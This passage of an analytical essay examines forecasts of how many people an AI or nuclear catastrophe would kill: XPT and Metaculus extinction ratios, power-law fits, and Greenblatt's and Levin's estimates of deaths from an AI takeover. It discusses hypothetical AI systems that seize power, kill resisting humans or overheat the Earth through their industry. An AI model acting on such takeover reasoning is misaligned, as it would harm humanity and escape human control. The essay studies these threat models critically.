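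LEAP's person-by-person method avoids the problem, but an analyst needs each person's answers to use it. Metaculus avoids it by asking directly about near-extinction. Forecasters have to think about how a catastrophe would unfold to answer that question, while someone who gives two separate probabilities may never have noticed what their ratio implies.

Rounding can distort the ratio when the probabilities are small. The XPT also surveyed 478 members of the public, whose medians for nuclear war by 2030 were 4 percent for catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction. That gives a ratio of 25 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the superforecasters. But someone who answers in whole percentages and gives 4 percent to catastrophe cannot produce a ratio between zero and 25 percent.

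### Both forecasts have to match

The ratio is valid only if the catastrophe forecast covers every event in the extinction forecast. Dividing the superforecasters' forecast for extinction by 2100 (0.38 percent) by their forecast for catastrophe by 2050 (0.73 percent) gives 52 percent, about three times the correct figure. This error is harder to notice than if the denominator were their forecast for catastrophe by 2030 (0.01 percent), which would give an impossible 3,800 percent.

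Differences in wording are harder to spot. Alongside the XPT's figures, Hadshar lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates of about 14 percent in the row for catastrophe and 5 percent in the row for extinction. Dividing the second by the first gives about 36 percent. But the 14 percent is for AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and do, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which need not kill anyone. The 5 percent is for an existential catastrophe, which could leave billions of people alive. The 36 percent is therefore a valid estimate of how often the first event would lead to the second, but it isn't an extinction ratio.

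The same list contains Metaculus forecasts of 3.99 percent for an AI catastrophe and 1.9 percent for a 95 percent fall in population. The second forecast is in the row for extinction, and treating it as an extinction forecast would give a ratio of 48 percent. That is twice the ratio for the XPT's AI experts, but much of the difference could come from the different threshold.

A ratio is also unreliable if its two forecasts come from different people. The first 44 answers to lbiii's question about AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 had a median of 1 percent but an average of 19.1 percent. Roughly half the answers were 1 percent or lower, so the rest must have averaged about 37 percent. The average answers to Metaculus's catastrophe questions around October 2024 imply a 14.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing 19.1 by 14.5 gives an extinction ratio of 132 percent. No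 forecaster could consistently consider extinction more likely than catastrophe, and perhaps nobody did, because the averages came from different groups.

The ratio calculated from medians at least looks plausible. By late 2025, the Metaculus forecast on lbiii's extinction question was 2 percent, and the Ragnarök series implied a 9.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, which gives a ratio of 21 percent. That is close to the XPT's 18 and 25 percent, but other Metaculus forecasts give a much lower ratio. They put the chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95 percent at 30 percent, and the chance of extinction after a fall of about that size, listed on jzima's page, at 22 percent. Multiplying the two gives 6.6 percent. The 22 percent covers falls from any cause, so the figure might be higher for an AI that kept on killing. Even so, the threefold difference between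 the two Metaculus estimates is a reason not to treat the agreement with the XPT as confirmation.

### How many people would die?

Even a perfectly measured extinction ratio leaves the average death toll very uncertain. Call the ratio *r*. In a share *r* of catastrophes, everyone dies, or so nearly everyone that the difference doesn't matter here. In the rest, at least 10 percent of people die. The average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe is therefore at least:

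*r* × 100% + (1 − *r*) × 10% = 10% + 90% × *r*

With the AI experts' ratio of 25 percent, the average catastrophe kills at least 32.5 percent of humanity, or about 2.7 billion people today. The average is that low only if every catastrophe short of extinction kills just ten percent of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. If each one leaves perhaps 6,000 survivors, just short of extinction, the average is almost 100 percent, though the extinction ratio is the same. With the superforecasters' ratio of 18 percent, the average lies between 26 and almost 100 percent.

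A question about a 95 percent fall raises the lower limit but barely affects the upper one. Suppose the forecasters who gave an extinction ratio of 25 percent also thought that 30 percent of catastrophes would kill at least 95 percent of people. Then 25 percent of catastrophes kill everyone, 5 percent kill between 95 and 100 percent, and 70 percent kill between 10 and 95 percent. The limits become:

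lowest average = 0.25 × 100% + 0.05 × 95% + 0.70 × 10% = 36.75%

highest average = 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 95% = 96.5%

The range is still so wide because 70 percent of the catastrophes could fall anywhere between the two thresholds. A question about the middle of the range would help much more. If the same forecasters thought that 40 percent of catastrophes would kill at least half of humanity, 60 percent would have to kill less than half:

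| Thresholds that forecasters answer | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent and extinction | 32.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 percent, 95 percent and extinction | 36.75% | 96.5% |
| 10 percent, 50 percent, 95 percent and extinction | 40.75% | 69.5% |

The Metaculus forecasts alone, without an extinction question, give similarly wide ranges for the average share of people killed in an AI catastrophe. The September 2023 forecast of 55 percent implies an average between 57 and 98 percent, and the 30 percent displayed in mid-2026 implies one between 36 and 97 percent.

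The 95 percent question is more useful for learning about survivors. In the example above, it shows that 70 percent of catastrophes leave more than 410 million people alive, whereas the extinction question alone shows only that 75 percent leave at least 5,000. That is a large improvement for someone who wants to know whether civilisation could recover, even though the average death toll is hardly any clearer.

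The limits are tight enough to compare the two groups' expected deaths (the death toll multiplied by its probability). If each group's medians are treated as one person's forecasts, the AI experts' forecasts imply between 320 and 984 million expected deaths from AI catastrophes by 2100, at today's population, and the superforecasters' imply between 45 and 175 million. These ranges don't overlap, so no assumption about the size of the catastrophes could make the two groups agree on expected deaths.

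### Fitting a curve

To estimate the probabilities between two thresholds, an analyst has to assume a shape for the curve. A common choice is a power law, in which multiplying the death toll by a fixed number always divides the probability by another fixed number. For catastrophes that kill at least 10 percent of people, it has this form, with *x* as a percentage of humanity and *a* as the exponent:

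P(at least *x* die | catastrophe) = (*x* ÷ 10)^(−*a*)

The Metaculus thresholds of 10 and 95 percent differ by a factor of 9.5, so the near-extinction ratio determines the exponent:

*a* = ln(1 ÷ ratio) ÷ ln 9.5

The weighted forecasts from September 2023 give an exponent of about 0.27 for AI and about 1.7 for nuclear war. The ratio for nuclear war was 2.1 percent (0.06 ÷ 2.86). In Steinhardt's count of past wars, famines and epidemics, the exponent was about 1.

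| Exponent | Fall in probability when the death toll doubles | Chance that a catastrophe kills at least half of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (AI) | 17% | 65% |
| 1 (past disasters) | 50% | 20% |
| 1.7 (nuclear war) | 70% | 6% |

The exponents summarize how differently Metaculus users saw the two dangers. They expected the probability of a nuclear catastrophe to fall quickly as its size rose above the ten percent threshold, even faster than the frequency of past disasters did, and the probability of an AI catastrophe to fall very slowly.

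But the fit is no evidence that either danger follows a power law, because a power law with one free exponent will pass exactly through any pair of forecasts like these. The exponent also depends heavily on the date of the forecast. Metaculus's unweighted AI forecast was 68 percent in October 2024, which gives an exponent of 0.17. It had fallen to 30 percent by the time Metaculus counted 309 forecasters, which gives 0.53. For nuclear war, the Metaculus forecast of 5 percent, from 196 forecasters, gives 1.3.

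Extending the curves beyond the two thresholds produces absurd results. Below the threshold of 10 percent of humanity killed, the nuclear curve reaches a probability of 100 percent at about 1.3 percent, which makes a nuclear war with 100 million deaths certain by 2100. Participants in Oxford in 2008 gave only a 30 percent chance of nuclear wars killing at least a million people. Beyond the extinction threshold, the AI curve gives a 45 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill twice as many people as exist.

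The curve is no better at separating near-extinction from extinction. The two are so close in deaths that the AI curve barely falls between them. It gives an extinction ratio of 54 percent, which would mean that nearly every near-extinction kills everyone. An equally simple curve based on survivors passes through the same two forecasts. With *s* as the percentage of humanity still alive, it is:

P(no more than *s* survive | catastrophe) = (*s* ÷ 90)^0.21

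This curve gives an extinction ratio of about 5 percent, because 5,000 people are a tiny fraction of 410 million. The XPT superforecasters' 18 percent lies between the two results. The Metaculus forecasts give no reason to measure deaths rather than survivors, and the choice changes the ratio by a factor of ten.

The survey by Sandberg and Bostrom allows a rough test of whether a single power law fits such forecasts, because it covered a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction for each cause. The median probability for nuclear war fell by a factor of three between a million deaths and a billion, a thousandfold increase in deaths. It fell by a factor of ten between a billion deaths and extinction, which was less than a sevenfold increase at the time. Those drops imply exponents of about 0.16 and 1.2, so a single power law doesn't describe the nuclear war forecasts. AI was the only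 one of the survey's eight causes for which the exponent was lower above a billion deaths than below. Its probability halved between a million deaths and a billion, then stayed the same from there to extinction.

A flat stretch like that could mean that forecasters had two kinds of AI disaster in mind. A mix of 45 percent accidents that kill 15 percent of humanity and 55 percent takeovers that kill everyone matches the Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 as well as the power law does. Under the power law, about one catastrophe in ten would kill between 50 and 95 percent of people, while under the mix none would. Forecasts at 10 and 95 percent can't distinguish between the two explanations, but asking whether half of humanity would die, and then whether 90 percent would, could.

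## Whom do forecasters expect to survive, and why?

XPT participants who thought extinction unlikely mostly expected the survivors to be people in remote places whom an AI would have no reason to hunt down. Others replied that an AI wouldn't have to hunt anyone if its industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Ryan Greenblatt and John Clark Levin later estimated that an AI takeover would kill, on average, about 50 and 89 percent of humanity, respectively. Their estimates differ partly because Levin thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill either a few people or nearly everyone.

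### Remote and harmless people

Hadshar quotes the XPT teams' written summaries of their members' arguments. One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult". The team thought tracking people down would take so many resources that an AI would have to make extinction its explicit aim.

Another team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted groups, which need nothing from the outside world. A disaster that killed everyone outside the Sahara would still have to kill 99.75 percent of the people in it to bring the population down to 5,000. If only the uncontacted groups were left, the deaths of just over half of them would be enough. A third team argued that a single isolated tribe could allow humanity to survive even the worst engineered pandemic. Even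 if it did, the tournament's rules would count humanity as extinct if the tribe had only 300 members.

The teams also doubted that an AI would want to kill such people. An AI at war with humanity would have only some humans as rivals, one team wrote, and it compared the others to raccoons, which pose so little threat that an AI wouldn't bother to exterminate them. Villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea can't shut down a data centre. Another team considered the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and thought that even this AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw material. A scientist at RAND also argues that extinction would be hard to bring about, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

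These arguments are strong if an AI kills people to win a conflict or sets off a war between countries, but weaker if most of the danger comes after the AI has won.

### Harm without a motive

Some XPT participants answered the logistical argument by saying that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of. That is true, but they could say the same in reply to any objection, so it does little to help a forecaster choose a probability.

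The better reply was that people could die as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that lowers oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding, and another an AI that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. A third suggested that rival AI systems might wipe out humanity while fighting each other. Being harmless would not help people in any of these cases, and living far from a city would help only in the last.

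The educational website AISafety.info addresses the XPT argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* It argues that nuclear explosions have a limited radius and immunity slows the spread of pandemics, but an AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Long before then, it might cover the land with infrastructure and overheat the planet.

How soon an AI's industry could overheat the Earth depends heavily on how fast it grows. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, an industry that began at humanity's present level and doubled its energy use every year would match the sunlight in less than 13 years. If the energy came from nuclear fusion or from collectors in space, the Earth would then have to shed twice as much heat as it does now, which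 would warm it by roughly 50°C. Almost nowhere would be habitable without artificial cooling. If the industry grew by 3 percent a year instead, it would take almost 300 years to reach that point, well beyond 2100, when the XPT's questions end.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gives two more reasons an AI might kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* The first is that living things contain energy. Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. He argues that even this small head start would let an AI reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands. The second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. This is a reason to kill or disarm engineers, but it hardly applies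 to an uncontacted tribe.

Competition for land could also kill people without any AI trying to kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots do nearly all the work and buy nearly everything, so covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and most starve within a few years of the world giving up farming. Groups that hunt and gather in forests might outlast everyone else, but the Sahara would be a poor refuge because it has some of the world's best land for solar panels.

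### Which arguments also bear on ten percent?

All these arguments affect the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. Only some of them affect the chance that ten percent of humanity would die:

| Argument | Effect on the chance of extinction | Does it also bear on the ten percent line? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote people are hard to reach | Lowers it | No, because most people aren't remote |
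| An AI has no reason to pursue harmless people | Lowers it | Hardly, because an AI could kill a billion others |
| People and their armies would fight back | Lowers it | Yes |
| AI could improve defences as well as attacks | Lowers it | Yes |
| An AI could find more resources in space | Lowers it | Yes, if it left the Earth alone |
| New technology could reach everyone | Raises it | Slightly, because existing dangers could already kill a tenth |
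| Side effects could make the Earth uninhabitable | Raises it | Yes |
| AI systems could compete with people for land and energy | Raises it | Yes |

If only the people in the Sahara and in the uncontacted groups survived, about 99.98 percent of humanity would be dead. A forecaster who accepts the first two arguments should therefore lower their forecast of extinction but barely change their forecast of catastrophe.

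One XPT team did argue that logistics would make it hard to kill ten percent of humanity, calling that threshold a "high bar". The argument is much weaker here than it is for reducing humanity to 5,000 survivors. China's cities alone have more than 900 million inhabitants, so a disaster could pass the threshold of 820 million deaths without reaching any remote villages. The Black Death probably killed more than ten percent of humanity without anyone planning it.

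Superforecasters and experts in the XPT had fairly similar extinction ratios for AI, so disagreement about remote survivors probably explains little of their dispute over AI.

### How much would an AI have to care?

Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in 2025, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The estimate assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized practically all power. In that case, Greenblatt guesses that on average about half of the people alive would die, and that there is about a 25 percent chance that everyone would. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

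Much of the estimate concerns the AI's industry, which Greenblatt agrees would kill everyone if the AI had no wish to keep people alive. But moving people into shelters, for instance, would probably delay the industry's growth by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by less than a billionth. A very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough to save them.

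An AI might get that preference from its training. It might also expect a reward from someone else who cares about people, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict that the other will do the same. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85 percent, and the chance that a slight motive would be too weak at 20 percent. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, be caught in a race with other AI systems, or simply never get round to helping. Together these guesses give:

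0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about a 70 percent chance that slight motives save most people from the AI's industry

A few smaller adjustments leave a 25 percent chance that the industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The other causes of death are an AI that actively wants people dead and the violence of the takeover itself:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
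|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 30% |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is 22 percent, which Greenblatt appears to round up. If 25 percent of takeovers kill everyone and the others kill 35 percent of people on average, then takeovers overall kill an average of 51 percent of people.

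The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted much of the reasoning but put that chance at 10 to 15 percent at most. With 15 percent, the calculation gives only a 12 percent chance that a slight motive would save most people.

Another commenter, on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still choose the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that the estimate concerns a different kind of caring, which is being willing to spend a tiny fraction of one's wealth, however large that wealth is. Few humans would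 kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this kind of caring was natural for humans but a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to do whatever earns the most reward.

In a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised the estimated chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction to about 25 percent. If the second number also covers only industrial growth, and the estimates for other causes stay the same, the total chance of extinction would be about 32 percent.

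Greenblatt's definition of extinction also differs from the XPT's. It requires every human to be dead within 300 years of the takeover. It counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, but not if they willingly become "uploads", digital copies of their minds. If everyone chose to become an upload, Greenblatt would not call it extinction, but an XPT judge would have to decide whether the copies were humans.

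### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that an AI would be unlikely to kill about half of humanity. If people saw an AI's industry destroying the conditions they need to survive, they would fight. Either they would stop the AI early, or the AI would kill them to remove the threat. Levin sees few stable situations in which an AI has killed billions and can safely ignore the rest.

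One XPT team had cited human resistance as a reason to forecast a lower chance of extinction, arguing that several countries' armed forces would try to stop an AI before it had the industry to kill everyone. This is compatible with Levin's view, because resistance can make an AI less likely to win but lead it to kill more people if it does. Villagers with no means of resisting might not be killed along with the armies, so Levin's argument supports a death toll of 99 percent better than one of 100 percent.

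Levin adds that defences often hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Airliner accidents are analogous. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, while few kill between a third and a half of the passengers. This is because only a narrow range of impacts would kill some passengers but not others.

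The airliner comparison is the weakest of these points, because passengers are all in one aircraft, while humanity is spread over a planet. Past plagues killed large shares of the population but left survivors. Levin could answer that an AI, unlike a plague, would search for survivors, but it might not.

Greenblatt is less convinced that violence would help an AI take over. Most human coups kill only a small fraction of the population, and an AI might do better to gain control gradually than to provoke everyone at once. Commenters pointed out that coup leaders usually want people to rule over, while an AI might not need any. Greenblatt still thought that killing people early could backfire, and that by the time an AI could do it safely, it might gain little from it.

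Levin's overall forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, has three parts:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99 percent of humanity killed | 8% |
| Less than 1 percent killed | 63% |

Levin says that this implies average deaths of about 89 percent if a takeover happens. The figure follows if takeovers are the 37 percent of cases in the first two rows and if those in the second kill half of humanity on average:

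(29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%

But some takeovers might kill almost nobody. If these takeovers made up ten of the 63 percentage points in the last row, the average for all takeovers would fall to 70 percent (33 ÷ 47). Greenblatt's 50 percent includes them, so part of the gap between the two estimates may come from different definitions of takeover.

Greenblatt's 35 percent average death toll for takeovers that stop short of extinction is also consistent with two peaks, since a third of these takeovers could kill nearly everyone and the rest almost nobody. But Greenblatt does expect some outcomes in the middle. In about 10 percent of takeovers, the AI's industry kills a large share of humanity without causing extinction. These add about 7 percentage points to the average, so they must kill about 70 percent of people on average.

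Both averages are conditional on a takeover, not on a catastrophe, so Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction is not an extinction ratio. A takeover might kill nobody, and AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over, for example through an accident. If every takeover killed at least a tenth of humanity, the ratio for takeovers would also be 25 percent. If as many takeovers as possible killed just under a tenth, while the averages stayed the same, only about 46 percent of takeovers would be catastrophes and the ratio would be about 55 percent.

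Levin's forecast gives a ratio of at least 78 percent (29 ÷ 37) if fewer than 5,000 people are kept alive in the first row.

Metaculus users' forecasts only loosely fit the two-peaked picture. On *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 38 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of a population below five billion. In July 2026, Metaculus also showed a 1 percent chance of human extinction within five years of AGI, based on 168 forecasters. Taken at face value, the two forecasts leave almost no chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity and spares the rest. However, they come from different people and are conditional only on AGI being developed, and most of the forecasters expect nothing terrible to follow. The median population forecast is 8.85 billion.

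### Two death tolls with the same ratio

The shape of the death toll matters a great deal to the number of survivors. Here are two invented sets of catastrophes, each with an extinction ratio of 20 percent, in a world of 8.2 billion people:

| Share of catastrophes | Two peaks: killed | Two peaks: alive | Spread: killed | Spread: alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | 0 | Everyone | 0 |
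| 20% | 12% | 7.2 billion | 90% | 0.8 billion |
| 20% | 12% | 7.2 billion | 60% | 3.3 billion |
| 20% | 12% | 7.2 billion | 40% | 4.9 billion |
| 20% | 12% | 7.2 billion | 20% | 6.6 billion |
| Average | 30% | 5.8 billion | 62% | 3.1 billion |

The average number of survivors differs by 2.7 billion between the two sets. In both, the chance of a 95 percent fall in population is 20 percent, but the chance that at least half of humanity dies is 20 percent in the set with two peaks and 60 percent in the spread-out set.

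The shape also affects how useful survival preparations are. In the first set, either everyone is dead or people don't need emergency food stores to avert a general collapse. In the second, one catastrophe in five leaves about 800 million people, who might depend on seed, tools and food that earlier generations had stored. Greenblatt and Levin still agree that their dispute shouldn't change most people's priorities much. Greenblatt thinks so because humanity would have lost control of its future after a takeover even if everyone survived.

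### Would the population recover?

Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* applies if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 but humanity doesn't go extinct within the next 20 years. In June 2026, its 31 forecasters gave recovery a 60.6 percent chance, down from 75 percent when there were 28.

The condition that humanity avoids extinction excludes some of the worst cases. Metaculus users have given a 22 percent chance of extinction in those 20 years, and Metaculus has also displayed 29 percent, with a range of 8 to 50 percent. Based on the 22 and 29 percent estimates, the chance that humanity both survives and returns to five billion people by 3000 is between 43 and 47 percent.

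That is a cautious forecast, since growing from 400 million to five billion in 900 years takes only about 0.28 percent a year. The human population grew by the same amount in about 600 years after the late Middle Ages. Forecasters may doubt that survivors could rebuild, or expect further disasters. They may also think that a prosperous society could choose to stay below five billion, so a "no" wouldn't necessarily mean that recovery had failed.

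Forecasters expect the population to regrow more slowly after a deeper fall. If it drops below 100 million, Metaculus users expect it to take 1,300 years to exceed one billion again. This estimate is very uncertain, and when the median was 1,241 years, Metaculus displayed a lower quartile of 451 years and an upper quartile above 3,000. Humanity first grew from 100 million to one billion in roughly 2,300 years, from about 500 BC to the early nineteenth century, so the median forecaster expects regrowth to be faster than the original growth.

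None of these questions specifies what caused the fall in population. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, the survivors would have the planet to themselves, and their numbers would depend on soil, climate, disease and how much knowledge they had kept. If an AI were still in control, their numbers would depend mostly on how much land and energy it left them.

If remote villagers are safe because they pose no threat to an AI, they could lose that safety by recovering. AISafety.info includes the condition that they don't start to rebuild civilisation. A world of five billion people with universities and chip factories could build a rival AI, which is why Soares thinks an AI would not leave people alone. An AI that tolerated a few million farmers might therefore act against them as soon as their numbers or technology grew.

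An AI whose goal was a larger human population could instead speed up recovery. At 2 percent a year, close to the fastest world population growth ever recorded, 400 million people would become five billion in about 130 years. If an AI supplied food, medicine and housing, recovery from the deeper fall would take far less time than the 1,300 years forecast.

The 20-year limit on the extinction question is another difficulty. If an AI's industry overheated the Earth 60 years after the fall, the extinction question would already have resolved "no", and the recovery question would also resolve "no". The recovery question would resolve the same way if an AI kept 300 million people in comfort until the year 3000.
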